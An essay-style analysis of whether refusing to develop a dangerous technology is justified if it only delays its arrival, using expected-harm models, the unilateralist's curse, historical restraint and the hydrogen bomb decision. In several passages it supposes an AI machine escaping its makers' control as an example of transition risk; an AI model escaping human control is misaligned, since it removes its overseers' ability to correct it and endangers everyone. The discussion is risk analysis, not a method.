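# Whether delaying a dangerous technology by a finite time justifies refusing to develop it

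## The argument that refusing only postpones the danger

People who could develop a technology capable of enormous damage can decline to do so. A common reply is that declining would achieve nothing, because someone else will develop the same thing a few years later. On this reasoning, refusing only delays the capability's arrival (the date when somebody first has a working version) by a finite time. Whether such a delay can justify refusing is partly a moral question and partly a factual one about risk. It matters most for technologies that might pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of some other permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

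Suppose a laboratory can develop a dangerous technology now, and if it refuses, someone else will develop it ten years later. The technology might be a method for making a pandemic pathogen, or a machine that its makers cannot control. It could cause a catastrophe that kills a very large number of people, perhaps everyone, or no catastrophe at all.

People have made this argument in very different settings. A programmer named Anderson wrote code for swarming behaviour after reading a novel about swarming robots that run amok. O'Reilly's *Who, me?* loosely paraphrases his thoughts, one of which was that if he did not write the code someone else would, and that others already had. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay on the dangers of powerful AI in January 2026. The commentator Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, reports with disapproval that Amodei says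 outright that others will go ahead regardless. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (artificial superintelligence) applies similar reasoning to whole industries, arguing that voluntary pauses by companies are no answer when states are racing for dominance in AI.

### The five premises

Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. The capability will arrive anyway.
2. So refusing changes only the date of the harm.
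3. Changing the date of a harm does not make it smaller.
4. Refusing has costs.
5. Only the difference an act makes to outcomes counts for or against it.

Therefore refusing is not justified.

Since the catastrophe may never happen, "harm" here has to mean expected harm, which is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. A cyclist with a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing a $1,000 bicycle this year and an even chance of losing a $20 lamp faces an expected loss of $10 on each. The two risks still feel different, as Kaplan-Moss stresses in *Thinking About Risk*. He notes that "medium" risk appears twice on a grid of likelihood against impact, once for unlikely but severe harms and once for likely but minor ones.

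With expected harm in hand, the whole argument fits on one line. Let *p* be the chance that building the capability now leads to catastrophe, and *h* the size of that catastrophe. Let *p′* and *h′* be the same quantities if someone builds it ten years later, let *q* be the chance that someone does, and let *c* be the cost of refusing. Then

gain from refusing = *ph* − *qp′h′* − *c*.

If the capability arrives anyway, *q* is 1. If refusing changes only the date, *p′* equals *p*, and if the date does not affect the size of the harm, *h′* equals *h*. Under these three premises, the two expected harms cancel, leaving −*c*, which is a loss by the fourth premise. The fifth premise links that loss to a conclusion about what the laboratory should do.

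In this form the argument is valid, so anyone who accepts all five premises must accept the conclusion. But even if a premise is false, refusing may still be unjustified. Suppose *p* and *p′* are both 10 per cent, *h* and *h′* are equal, and *q* is 0.9 because there is some chance that nobody else ever builds the technology. Refusing then cuts the expected harm from 10 per cent of *h* to 9 per cent. Whether that reduction justifies refusing depends on how large *h* is relative to *c*.

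### Will it arrive anyway?

The first premise is true by stipulation in the laboratory's case. In other cases, it rules out the possibility of prevention, where the capability, or the catastrophe it could cause, never comes. The premise is false if there is a real chance that nobody will ever develop the capability after a refusal.

The best-known general support for this argument is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's technology completion conjecture. As Anders Sandberg reports it in *Differential Technology Development*, the conjecture holds that if scientific and technological effort does not effectively cease, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Sandberg's illustrations include Charles Babbage's mechanical computer, which Babbage envisioned in the 1820s and engineers had mostly built by 1991. The example supports the claim that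 a technology will be built eventually, but not that it will be built within ten years. The conjecture concerns the whole span of history and gives no dates.

Sandberg adds that one developer's restraint may not prevent a dangerous project, because of what he and others call the unilateralist's curse. It arises when several well-meaning groups separately judge whether to attempt a project that would do more harm than good, and each may judge wrongly. If each of twenty laboratories has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly going ahead, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. That chance approaches one as the number of laboratories grows, even if none of them is reckless.

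States have, however, at least held back some technologies. A 1995 United Nations protocol banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them on a battlefield, and Sandberg finds wide support for the ban and little apparent interest in building the weapons. He judges that none of the bans he surveys has been completely effective, so a ban meant to prevent a technology may only delay it. How replaceable a developer is, meaning how far others would do the same work without it, varies a good deal between technologies.

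### Does only the date change?

The "so" in the second premise leaves out how the arrival of a capability leads to catastrophe. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought, 2024), the philosopher Toby Ord imagines a technology that inevitably leads to human extinction soon after its discovery, like nuclear weapons but more accessible and more destructive. He calls this end time "endogenous" because progress itself brings it about, whereas an "exogenous" end time depends on the calendar. With such a technology, postponing the discovery only postpones the extinction. But for a capability that only *might* cause catastrophe, the premise is false if the chance of catastrophe depends on when the capability arrives or who builds it.

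A hazard rate describes how a chance changes over time. It is the probability per unit of time that something happens, given that it has not happened yet. For example, the website Clearer Thinking (2018) puts unwanted pregnancies with copper IUDs at 8 in 100 over ten years of normal use. If the risk is the same every year, the hazard rate is about 0.8 per cent a year, which is low enough to ignore in any one year but harder to ignore over ten.

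If an event has a constant yearly hazard rate *r*, the chance that it happens within *T* years is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*T*. Adding the risks gives nearly the same answer when the risk is small and the repeats are few. In *Shortcuts With Chained Probabilities*, jefftk (2021) calculates that taking a one-in-a-million risk twice comes to just under two in a million. Adding is less accurate for larger risks. The chance of at least one 1 in two rolls of a die is about 31 per cent, while adding gives 33. Over long periods, even a tiny yearly risk adds up to a large one. A yearly risk of 0.1 per cent comes to about 10 per cent over a century, 63 per cent over a thousand years and 99 per cent over five thousand. *What is existential security?* concludes that even a very low but stable yearly risk practically guarantees that humanity will eventually suffer an existential catastrophe.

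A state risk accumulates for as long as the world remains in some vulnerable condition, while a transition risk comes once, in passing from one condition to another. (Bostrom calls the second kind "step risk"; "transition risk" is Ord's term.) If a house has bad wiring, the state risk is the chance of a fire, which grows a little with every night the family sleeps there. The transition risk is the danger of the repair itself. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* uses asteroids as an example of state risk, since unless someone deflects them, the chance that one of a given size hits Earth by 2030 is higher than the chance of a hit by 2029. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives the creation of the first superintelligent AI as an example of a transition risk, in which danger spikes during or just after a single event.

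According to the EA Forum entry, there is no presumption for or against postponing a transition risk, because the danger does not generally depend on how long the transition takes. The right choice depends on the particular risk. For the family in the house, putting off the electrician by a month helps if a better one is free next month. If the same electrician would come with the same tools, the delay only leaves the family with the old wiring for another month. Andy Fitch, interviewing Ord about his book *The Precipice*, was less guarded, suggesting roughly that state risks should be met as fast as possible and transition risks managed as sustainably as possible.

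A single technology can also carry both kinds of risk. Inventing a weapon is a transition, and living for decades in a world that has it is a state. The laboratory's case leaves open which risk matters more, and the answer affects how much a ten-year delay could change.

### Does a later harm count for less?

Decker comes close to stating the third premise in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He writes that for someone who regards death as bad in itself, the date at which deaths occur is not that important. But people who die ten years from now will have lived those ten years first. The premise is false if a catastrophe of the same kind does less damage when it comes later.

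What counts as damage depends on whose lives one thinks matter. On the total view, an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, including the well-being of people not yet conceived. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people, and many versions count only people now alive. If a couple is deciding whether to have a child who would be happy, the total view counts the child's life as a gain, while a person-affecting view limited to existing people counts only the benefits to the parents and others already alive.

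The two views can also disagree about a delay. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, notes that the person-affecting view favours speed, since people alive today are at risk of dying within the century and advanced technology might save them. The non-identity problem adds a further complication, because a ten-year delay changes who is born, and the people born after it would not have existed without it.

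### What does refusing cost?

Refusing to develop a capability means losing any good it would have done. The laboratory may also lose income and influence over how others use the technology. The fourth premise is false if the capability has no worthwhile use and the laboratory has something equally good to do instead. That seems unlikely for most of the disputed technologies, and the remaining disagreement is about how large the loss is.

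Part of the harm of delay comes from background risk, the risk of catastrophe or death from everything other than the technology in question. A patient who puts off a dangerous heart operation for a year can still die in a car crash during that year. Delay does more harm if the technology would have protected people from some of these dangers. For humanity as a whole, *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* takes its figures from *The Precipice*, where Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe at about 1 in 10,000 per century from all natural causes and about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. Spread evenly over the century, these risks are about 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 for the laboratory's ten years. These are one philosopher's estimates, and they leave out future technologies such as synthetic biology and nanotechnology, which according to the same paper are the largest source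 of existential risk apart from AI.

Ord uses the word "background" more narrowly, to mean natural risks. He told Fitch that the risks humanity poses to itself rose above this background only in the twentieth century, with the atomic bomb. In the wider sense, nuclear war is a background risk for a laboratory working on pathogens, and an engineered pandemic is a background risk for one working on AI. For any one person, the background also includes ordinary illness and old age, which are far more likely to kill them over ten years than any of these other dangers.

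### Is the difference all that counts?

The first four premises concern what would happen and how good or bad it would be. The fifth, that only the difference an act makes can count against it, is a claim about right and wrong, and someone could accept the other four and still reject it. Suppose a man buys a bicycle he knows is stolen, while another buyer waits behind him with the same money. The thief does equally well whichever of them buys it, and the owner never gets it back, so the fifth premise implies that nothing counts against the purchase. The premise is false if an act can be wrong for some other reason, for example because it exposes others to mortal danger without their agreement.

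Decker raises a problem for any rule against endangering others. People raise one another's risk of death all the time, by driving to work or by talking to someone while carrying the flu. Anyone who holds such a rule has to explain why it forbids the laboratory's project but permits the drive to work. The difference in scale is an obvious candidate, but appealing to it also means arguing about the actual numbers.

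### Three things called refusal

"Refusal" can mean several decisions, and the argument's premises fit some better than others. Suppose the water in a public pool looks questionable. One swimmer can stay out, or the manager can close the pool, either for two weeks or until a test comes back clean.

The swimmer's choice corresponds to one actor's abstention, which is what the laboratory in the running case is considering. Its refusal would delay the technology only if others are slower to develop it. Sandberg describes a large-scale abstention, the 1996 Dickey-Wicker amendment, which barred United States federal money from research that creates, destroys or harms human embryos. Private funders continued to support the research, individual states funded it to stop it from moving abroad, and the field continues in the United States and elsewhere.

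A fixed-length moratorium binds a group of developers until a known date. If the group includes whoever would have come second, the length of the delay depends on whether everyone complies, rather than on how far behind the second developer was. Sandberg's survey suggests that compliance is easier when the technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, and when a single body makes and enforces the decision. Because a moratorium is finite by design, its supporters can accept that the technology will eventually be developed, but their case depends on the delay having some value.

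Some halts last until a condition is met, such as having a working vaccine against the pathogen or a reliable way to check what a machine will do before anyone switches it on. Such a halt could end within months or never, so nobody can tell at the outset whether it will be temporary or permanent. It can also reduce the danger as well as postpone it, if the condition is the right one. If a manager closes a beach until the water passes a test, and the test detects what makes swimmers ill, people who swim after it reopens face a smaller risk than those who would have swum before, but they face the same risk if it tests for the wrong thing.

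## How long one developer's refusal delays a technology

In the laboratory's case, the delay is assumed to be ten years. A real developer has to estimate the delay, which might be a few weeks or several decades, depending on how many others are working on the same technology and how they react to the refusal.

### The technological completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) sets out the conjecture himself. Unless science and technology more or less come to a halt, he expects people to gain every important basic capability that any possible technology could give them.

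His reason is that neglecting a capability delays it but does not prevent it. Funding decisions affect which capabilities come first, but in time researchers either reach the neglected one by an indirect route, or general improvements in instruments and understanding make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. If every government stopped funding work on deadlier pathogens, drug companies would still improve the machines that synthesize DNA, and the work would get cheaper until a small group could afford it.

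Bostrom remarks in the same essay that it may be very hard to predict where a traveller will be after an hour, yet easy to predict that she will have arrived after five. The conjecture is about where technological development ends up, not how long it takes, so someone who accepts it could still think that the laboratory's refusal would delay the technology by a month, or by three centuries.

Bostrom gives two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach however long people tried, or people might never develop some possible technology even though research in general continued. A permanent ban is meant to bring about the second outcome, so anyone who cites the conjecture against such a ban is assuming that the ban will fail. Bostrom calls the conjecture a bolder version of a milder idea, that *most* important capabilities will arrive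 in the long run. The milder idea allows exceptions, and a permanently banned technology could be one of them.

### Delay with many developers

A simple model relates the delay to the number of developers. Suppose *N* developers work independently, and each has the same constant chance *L* per year of succeeding. The yearly chances add up to a combined hazard rate of *NL*, so the first success takes 1/(*NL*) years on average. If one developer refuses, *N* − 1 remain, and the average wait rises to 1/((*N* − 1)*L*). The difference is

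delay from one refusal = 1/((*N* − 1)*L*) − 1/(*NL*) = 1/(*LN*(*N* − 1)).

If each developer working alone would take 50 years on average, *L* is 0.02, and the delays are:

| Developers | Average wait if all continue | Average wait if one refuses | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 years | 50 years | 25 years |
| 3 | 16.7 years | 25 years | 8.3 years |
| 5 | 10 years | 12.5 years | 2.5 years |
| 10 | 5 years | 5.6 years | 6.7 months |
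| 20 | 2.5 years | 2.6 years | about 7 weeks |

The averages combine very uneven outcomes. With ten developers, there is a 90% chance that another developer would have succeeded first anyway, so the refusal delays nothing. In the other 10% of cases, the refusal delays the technology by 5.6 years on average, until one of the other nine succeeds. Ten percent of 5.6 years is the 6.7 months in the table. A developer that knows it is about to succeed first should therefore expect its refusal to delay the technology by 5.6 years.

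The laboratory is in that position, since it can build the capability now. An average wait of ten years would be consistent with five rivals, each of which would take an average of 50 years alone. In that case, there is about a 10 per cent chance that a rival succeeds within the first year, and about a 14 per cent chance that none has succeeded after twenty.

Each additional refusal also adds more delay than the one before. If five of the ten developers refuse, the average wait rises from five years to ten. That adds five years, whereas five separate delays of 6.7 months would add less than three. If eight have already refused, the ninth refusal adds 25 years. So a developer whose refusal would achieve almost nothing alone may still have good reason to look for others who would refuse too.

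### Leaders and rivals

The model treats success as pure luck, so a developer with twenty years of work is no closer than a beginner, but in most real projects, progress accumulates. If one developer is clearly ahead, its refusal delays the technology by the length of its lead over the runner-up, and a refusal by anyone further back may not delay it at all.

The gap between one developer and the next can be very hard to judge. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the United States Navy predicted that the Soviet Union would not have an atomic bomb until 1965, the Army guessed 1960, and the Air Force said by 1952. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. The physicist Herbert York, in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), recalls that most American atomic scientists were much closer, having estimated at the end of the war that the Soviets would need four or five years. The interval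 between the first American test and the first Soviet one was four years and six weeks. The Navy's prediction implied a lead about five times as long.

A rival may also be close behind only because it is copying the leader. Suppose it repeats each of the leader's steps three years later. If the leader stops, the rival will have no new steps to copy, and may need ten years for work that would have taken it three. The leader's refusal would then delay the technology by more than the three-year gap between them.

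Some rivals hurry only because the leader does and would slow down if it withdrew, but others might speed up because they could now finish first. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* argues that in a race, the first organisation to build a superintelligence may be one that skipped the safety work, because that left it with less to do. A careful developer may therefore not be the leader, and its refusal might not delay the technology.

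Rivals also learn from a public refusal. They might conclude that the technology is too dangerous to build, but they might also conclude that people who understand the subject expect it to work.

A developer's refusal to publish protects a secret only until someone else publishes it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, give the example of the hydrogen bomb's mechanism. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew it, and each had decided to keep it secret. Then staff at the *Progressive* magazine, who believed that secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, worked out the mechanism and published it. They accepted that this might help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa to build the bomb. After that, no government could restore the secret by staying silent. For the same reason, a laboratory that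 has already published its methods has less to gain by declining to build the final device.

### How long a shared refusal lasts

The unilateralist's curse limits how long several developers can hold back together. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each developer estimates the value of going ahead, with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a single developer goes ahead by mistake about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one does so is about 50 per cent with four developers and 82 per cent with ten. Developers who stood to profit would presumably go ahead sooner than these well-meaning ones.

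Those figures are for a single decision, but developers who share a refusal face the same decision repeatedly as staff, governments and evidence change. If each of ten developers has a 1 per cent chance per year of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one does is about 9.6 per cent per year, and the refusal lasts about ten years on average. With a hundred such developers, it lasts less than two years on average.

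The physicist Joseph Rotblat's refusal to share the idea of an atomic bomb lasted less than a year. In 1939 he noticed that uranium fission released more neutrons than it used, which meant that a chain reaction could produce an enormous explosion, and he vowed to tell no one. When war broke out, he judged that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and told colleagues about his idea, which set off the British atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

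Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. A developer tempted to go ahead alone can reason that its decision matters only if every other developer has decided against the technology. In that case it is the most optimistic of the group, and probably too optimistic. In one version of their model, going ahead is worthwhile only if the developer's estimate of the value exceeds 0.54 when there are two developers, or 1 when there are four. Developers can also agree to decide together. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists stopped research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until February 1975, when participants at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

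A collective agreement to refuse may be hard to start because one developer may be able to block it. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse also applies in reverse when a project needs everyone's consent, as with a treaty that takes effect only if every signatory ratifies it. Even if the agreement takes effect, it may be easy to break.

Critics have questioned how serious the curse is. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that it doesn't afflict all agents, since those who know they are fallible can allow for it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* relies on a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that mavericks who acted against the opinion of their time often brought about what people now regard as progress. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that people may remember the successful mavericks better, and that past societies may have discouraged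 initiative so strongly that some excess of it did good. This second dispute makes little difference to how long a refusal lasts, because breaking ranks ends the refusal whether or not it is usually a good thing.

### The record of restraint

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* provides some historical evidence on how often people hold back from a tempting technology. It collects cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but did not pursue it because of the downsides for others. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that the group has investigated: geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine challenge trials.

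*What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) describes how geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine challenge trials were held back. Geoengineering could be worth $1–10 trillion a year by reducing global warming, at a cost of $1–10 billion a year, but climate scientists and activist groups have effectively prevented research on it. Italy banned nuclear power, and safety oversight in the United States made plants about ten times as expensive to build. Challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, might have brought COVID vaccines forward by more than a month, but researchers did not run the first one until several vaccines had won approval by the usual methods.

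Only geoengineering comes close to being a capability that nobody has developed. Nuclear power has spread around the world since the 1950s, and researchers ran at least 60 challenge trials between 1970 and 2018. People held back from using both after they already existed, so these cases are weak evidence about how long a refusal delays a first working version. They still have some relevance, because Korzekwa argues that less use also slows development. Nuclear plants became cheaper as countries built more of them until about 1970, when regulation and public opposition reduced construction and costs began to rise.

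The geoengineering case also shows how suddenly restraint can end. AI Impacts dates the proposal to 1974 and the end of the scientific taboo on it to 2006, when one influential climate scientist, Paul Crutzen, broke the taboo by publishing a paper on cooling the planet with aerosols. The taboo had lasted up to 32 years. Within two years of Crutzen's paper, the number of papers on the subject had grown more than twentyfold.

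Korzekwa mainly questions whether any developer was really tempted to cool the climate. Society would benefit from a cooler climate, but a company that cooled it could not charge everyone who benefited. If nobody could have profited, that may explain the lack of progress better than restraint does.

*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), an essay by the researcher Matthijs Maas, covers a broader set of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, although many people at the time thought them inevitable. Elsewhere, Maas lists about 160 candidates and cautions that many need much more investigation. The candidates include nuclear-powered aircraft, a Soviet forerunner of the internet, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states have undertaken or considered.

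These cases vary in what they can support. Most states that gave up a nuclear weapons programme did so when other states already had the weapon, so their restraint limited its spread without delaying its arrival. Maas also includes electric cars, which had as much of the American market as petrol cars in the 1900s. He suggests they lost it partly because drivers saw petrol cars as more masculine. Poor batteries are an obvious alternative explanation, and if they were the real cause, the decline of electric cars was not a case of restraint.

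Researchers also can't tell from these cases how common restraint is, because they searched specifically for examples of it. AI Impacts looks for candidates by brainstorming, asking people and searching related work, and then chooses promising ones to study. Even if Maas's 160 candidates are all genuine, nobody knows how many dangerous but tempting technologies they came from. Restraint would be normal if the total were 200, but rare if it were 10,000.

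Abandoned ideas also leave few traces, which creates a bias in the other direction. Chappidi and Singh (2026) observe in *To Build or Not to Build?* that outsiders can see little of how organisations decide whether to build an AI system. If a ministry rejected a weapon in a secret memo in 1960, lists of abandoned technologies probably omit it.

While a restraint continues, nobody can tell whether it has prevented a technology or only delayed it, and AI Impacts lists all three of the cases it investigated as lasting "to present". A technology that people resisted for forty years and then built would be better evidence of how long delays last, but a search for technologies that nobody pursued will tend to miss it. A few genuine cases are enough to refute the claim that somebody always builds whatever is possible and profitable as soon as they can, but not to estimate how likely the next refusal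 is to succeed.

Korzekwa also notes that the danger from most past technologies grew with the number of copies, so two nuclear plants were about twice as worrying as one. If a single AI system could endanger the whole world, restraint as effective as it has been for nuclear power would still be inadequate. The same is true of the laboratory's technology if one working version is enough to cause the catastrophe.

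### The American decision to build the hydrogen bomb

The hydrogen bomb had two main developers, and the dates of its tests are on record. York has tried to work out what would have changed if the United States had refused to develop it. After the Soviet atomic test of August 1949, some American scientists and officials pressed for a crash programme to build the "Super", a fusion bomb that might be 1,000 times as powerful as the bombs dropped on Japan. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, for advice on the proposal.

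The committee met on 29 and 30 October 1949, with eight of its nine members present. It favoured producing more material for fission bombs, developing battlefield versions, and researching "boosting", which uses a little fusion fuel to make a fission bomb more efficient. It gave a determined effort on the Super "a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years". But all eight members opposed an all-out programme to build it. Six of them wrote that such a bomb "might become a weapon of genocide" and should never be produced. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the president to renounce it and invite other nations to make the same pledge.

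Both groups considered the possibility that the Soviet Union would build the hydrogen bomb anyway. The six answered that American work on it would not deter the Soviets, and that if the Soviets ever used one, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. Fermi and Rabi agreed about retaliation, and added that other countries would probably be able to detect a test. The committee therefore opposed development even if the Soviets would go ahead, because its members thought that letting them go first would be less dangerous than their opponents feared.

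President Truman rejected the advice early in 1950. According to Arms Control Wonk (2011), he could not be sure that Stalin would show similar restraint. The chemist Harold Urey, though unhappy about the bomb, argued that deliberately losing the arms race would mean losing American liberties. Truman's doubts look reasonable in hindsight, since York reports that the United States and the Soviet Union began high-priority programmes at about the same time, in late 1949 and early 1950, after studying the subject for years.

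The main tests came in this order:

| Date | Country | Test |
|---|---|---|
| November 1952 | United States | "Mike", the first superbomb, 10 megatons |
| November 1952 | United States | "King", a fission bomb, 500 kilotons |
| August 1953 | Soviet Union | "Joe 4", partly fusion, almost 500 kilotons |
| March 1954 | United States | "Bravo", a superbomb suited to delivery by aircraft, 15 megatons |
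| November 1955 | Soviet Union | First Soviet superbomb, a few megatons |

*The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) notes that the Soviet Joe 4 bomb could be dropped from an aircraft and had 20 times the power of the Nagasaki bomb. But it needed a comparatively large amount of fission fuel to ignite a small amount of fusion fuel, and York does not count it as a superbomb. By his standard, the first Soviet superbomb test came three years after the US Mike test and 20 months after the US Bravo test.

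York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, set out his reconstruction in the 1975 article and then in a book, *The Advisors*. He imagines that the United States gives up the Super in 1950 but improves its fission bombs, and that the Soviets ignore this restraint and test Joe 4 in August 1953, as they actually did. The Americans detect the test, realise that it is partly thermonuclear, and start a crash programme. Faster computers and the results of the boosting experiments help them test a superbomb between September 1955 and April 1956.

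He then considers two dates for the Soviet superbomb. In his "worst plausible" world, it comes in November 1955, as it did in reality, and the two countries get the weapon at almost the same time. In his "most probable" world, it comes in 1957 or 1958, because the Soviets could not have learned from the Mike test that a much better design existed, or studied the test's radioactive fallout for clues.

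In both worlds, the refusal delays the first superbomb by about three years. The simple model gives a similar figure. If each developer has an even chance of succeeding within five years, the average wait is 7.2 years with one developer and 3.6 years with two equally capable ones, so one refusal delays the technology by 3.6 years. The agreement is partly luck, because the delay in York's most probable world ends when the country that refused changes its mind, which the model leaves out. Had the United States held to its refusal after Joe 4, the first superbomb would have come in 1957 or 1958 at the earliest, and probably later, since York's Soviet date assumes that the Soviets had learned from an earlier American test.

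York also describes a better outcome, in which the delay lasted until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were both in power. They were more interested in arms limitation than their predecessors and might have agreed to stop the superbomb altogether. He gives this much less than an even chance, but thinks it was worth a small risk. He considers the risk small because the United States had many more fission bombs than the Soviet Union, as well as the 500-kiloton King design. It also takes several years to get from a first test to a large stockpile, so a Soviet lead of a few months would have mattered little.

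How much the Soviets learned from the Mike test is still in dispute. In a 1990 article republished by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), Daniel Hirsch and William Mathews argue that the fallout may well have revealed the essential secret, strong compression of the fusion fuel. They found that British scientists did learn this from debris the Americans gave them from the 1955 Soviet test. But Soviet participants later claimed to have bungled their analysis of the American fallout. If the Soviets found the design without help, York's worst plausible world becomes more likely, although knowing that Mike had worked may still have spurred them on.

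The American date is uncertain too, because it depends on when someone would have had the right idea. The American Nuclear Society's *The spark of the Super* recounts that calculations kept showing the original design would fail, until Stanislaw Ulam proposed a two-stage bomb in February 1951, a year after Truman's decision. York assumes the Americans would have found something similar just as quickly after 1953. Without the programme Truman ordered, the idea might have come years later, or a Soviet physicist might have had it first.

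## What a delay does to the probability of catastrophe

The second premise of the argument against refusing is that refusal changes only the date of the harm. Whether that is true depends on how the danger develops once the capability exists. The table gives the chance of survival in four cases, assuming that the laboratory's refusal delays the technology by exactly ten years, the eventual developer is as careful as the laboratory, and nothing else threatens humanity in the meantime. Where the danger lasts for years, the hazard rate is 1 per cent a year from the day the technology arrives.

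| How the danger behaves | Survival if built now | Survival if built ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| Ends on a fixed date, 50 years from now | 60.5% | 66.9% |
| Ends 50 years after arrival | 60.5% | 60.5% |
| Never ends | Zero in the long run; catastrophe comes after about 100 years on average | Zero in the long run; catastrophe comes after about 110 years on average |
| Comes once, at arrival, with a 10% chance of catastrophe | 90% | 90% |

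Suppose the technology is a method for making a pandemic pathogen, and a universal vaccine would end the danger. If the vaccine will be ready in 50 years whatever the laboratory does, developing the method now exposes the world to 50 years of risk. With a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, the chance of avoiding one for the whole period is 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5 per cent. Developing the method ten years later leaves 40 years of risk and raises that chance to 0.99⁴⁰, or 66.9 per cent. The delay cuts the risk of catastrophe from 39.5 to 33.1 per cent, so the second premise is false.

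But vaccine researchers may be unable to start until they have the pathogen. If their work then takes 50 years, the world faces 50 dangerous years with or without a delay, and the delay only postpones them.

If no vaccine can ever work, the danger never ends. The delay still improves the odds of surviving to any particular date, and raises the chance of surviving the next hundred years, for example, from 36.6 to 40.5 per cent. But with or without the delay, the chance of survival shrinks towards zero over longer periods, so the delay only adds about ten years to the average time before a catastrophe.

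The danger may also come all at once, as with a machine that either escapes its makers' control when they switch it on or never does. If the chance of escape is 10 per cent, it is still 10 per cent after a ten-year delay. The delay gives people ten more years before the catastrophe if the machine escapes, but it also makes them wait ten years longer for any benefits if it does not.

A delay lowers the probability of catastrophe only if something that reduces the danger advances, even slowly, before the technology arrives. In the pathogen case, this is vaccine research. If researchers work at half speed without the pathogen, they do five years' worth of work during a ten-year delay, which leaves 45 dangerous years and a 63.6 per cent chance of survival. In the machine case, the equivalent is research that lowers the 10 per cent risk before anyone switches the machine on.

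The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, builds this condition into a model of an AI company, in which extra time is valuable only if safety research turns it into protection. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much protection a month of such research provides. Whether defences can outpace a threat depends on the technology, and for AI the answer is still largely guesswork.

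Things that increase the danger can also advance during a delay. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* gives war and a "hardware overhang" as possible examples for AI. A hardware overhang is a stock of computing power that builds up before anyone has the software to exploit it, so the first dangerous program has more machines to run on. If computers became cheaper during a ten-year delay and this raised the chance of losing control from 10 to 12 per cent, the delay would lower the chance of survival from 90 to 88 per cent.

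### When waiting is dangerous too

Other things also threaten humanity during a ten-year delay, and *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* argues that superintelligent AI could reduce most of those risks. Delay tends to lower the total risk if the risk from AI is high relative to the sum of the others, and to raise it if the risk from AI is relatively low.

Suppose that other dangers carry a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe over the ten years, and that the machine would end them all if it worked. Building it now gives a 90 per cent chance of survival. Building it ten years later gives 0.99 × 0.9, or 89.1 per cent. To make up the difference, research during the delay has to cut the machine's own risk from 10 to about 9.1 per cent. Ord's figures for natural disasters and nuclear war are much lower, totalling about 0.01 per cent over ten years. With those figures, a fall from 10 to 9.99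 per cent would be enough.

Weaker versions of the technology may also be in use already. Gan's model includes both a state risk from the AI systems in use and a transition risk from each advance to a stronger system. Slowing down spreads the same advances over more months, which adds state risk and leaves transition risk unchanged. In this model, a slowdown therefore raises the total risk if nobody does any safety research during it. During a complete pause, the transition risk stops but the state risk continues.

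In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) make a similar point about technology as a whole. They argue that if any risky technology already exists, stopping technological growth is not safe, and they find that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Growth brings protective technologies sooner, and it makes societies richer and so more willing to pay for safety. The paper's 2024 version adds that faster growth shortens the time spent at each level of technology, including the dangerous ones.

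Their argument is a serious objection to slowing everything down, but a weaker one to the laboratory's refusal, because the laboratory would hold back only one capability while vaccines, safety research and economic growth continued.

"Existential Risk and Growth" also considers one-off risks. In a passage quoted by 2PM (2026) in *On "Existential Risk and Growth"*, it notes that cumulative risk stays the same if faster growth only brings forward the date of risky experiments. The exception is when the hazard rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments. Suppose one experiment a year carries a 0.1 per cent risk, and the yearly risk grows with the square of the number of experiments that year. Ten experiments in one year then carry a 10 per cent risk, while one a year for ten years carries about 1 per cent in total. A slower pace can therefore reduce the risk even if nobody learns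 anything along the way, but postponing all ten experiments to a single later year would not.

### Ord on advancing all progress

In an essay for Forethought, Ord considers the reverse of a delay and asks what would happen if science, technology, the economy and social norms all moved ahead by a year. If quality of life rises over time, people would reach each level a year sooner. The lasting value of this depends on whether humanity's eventual end would also come sooner.

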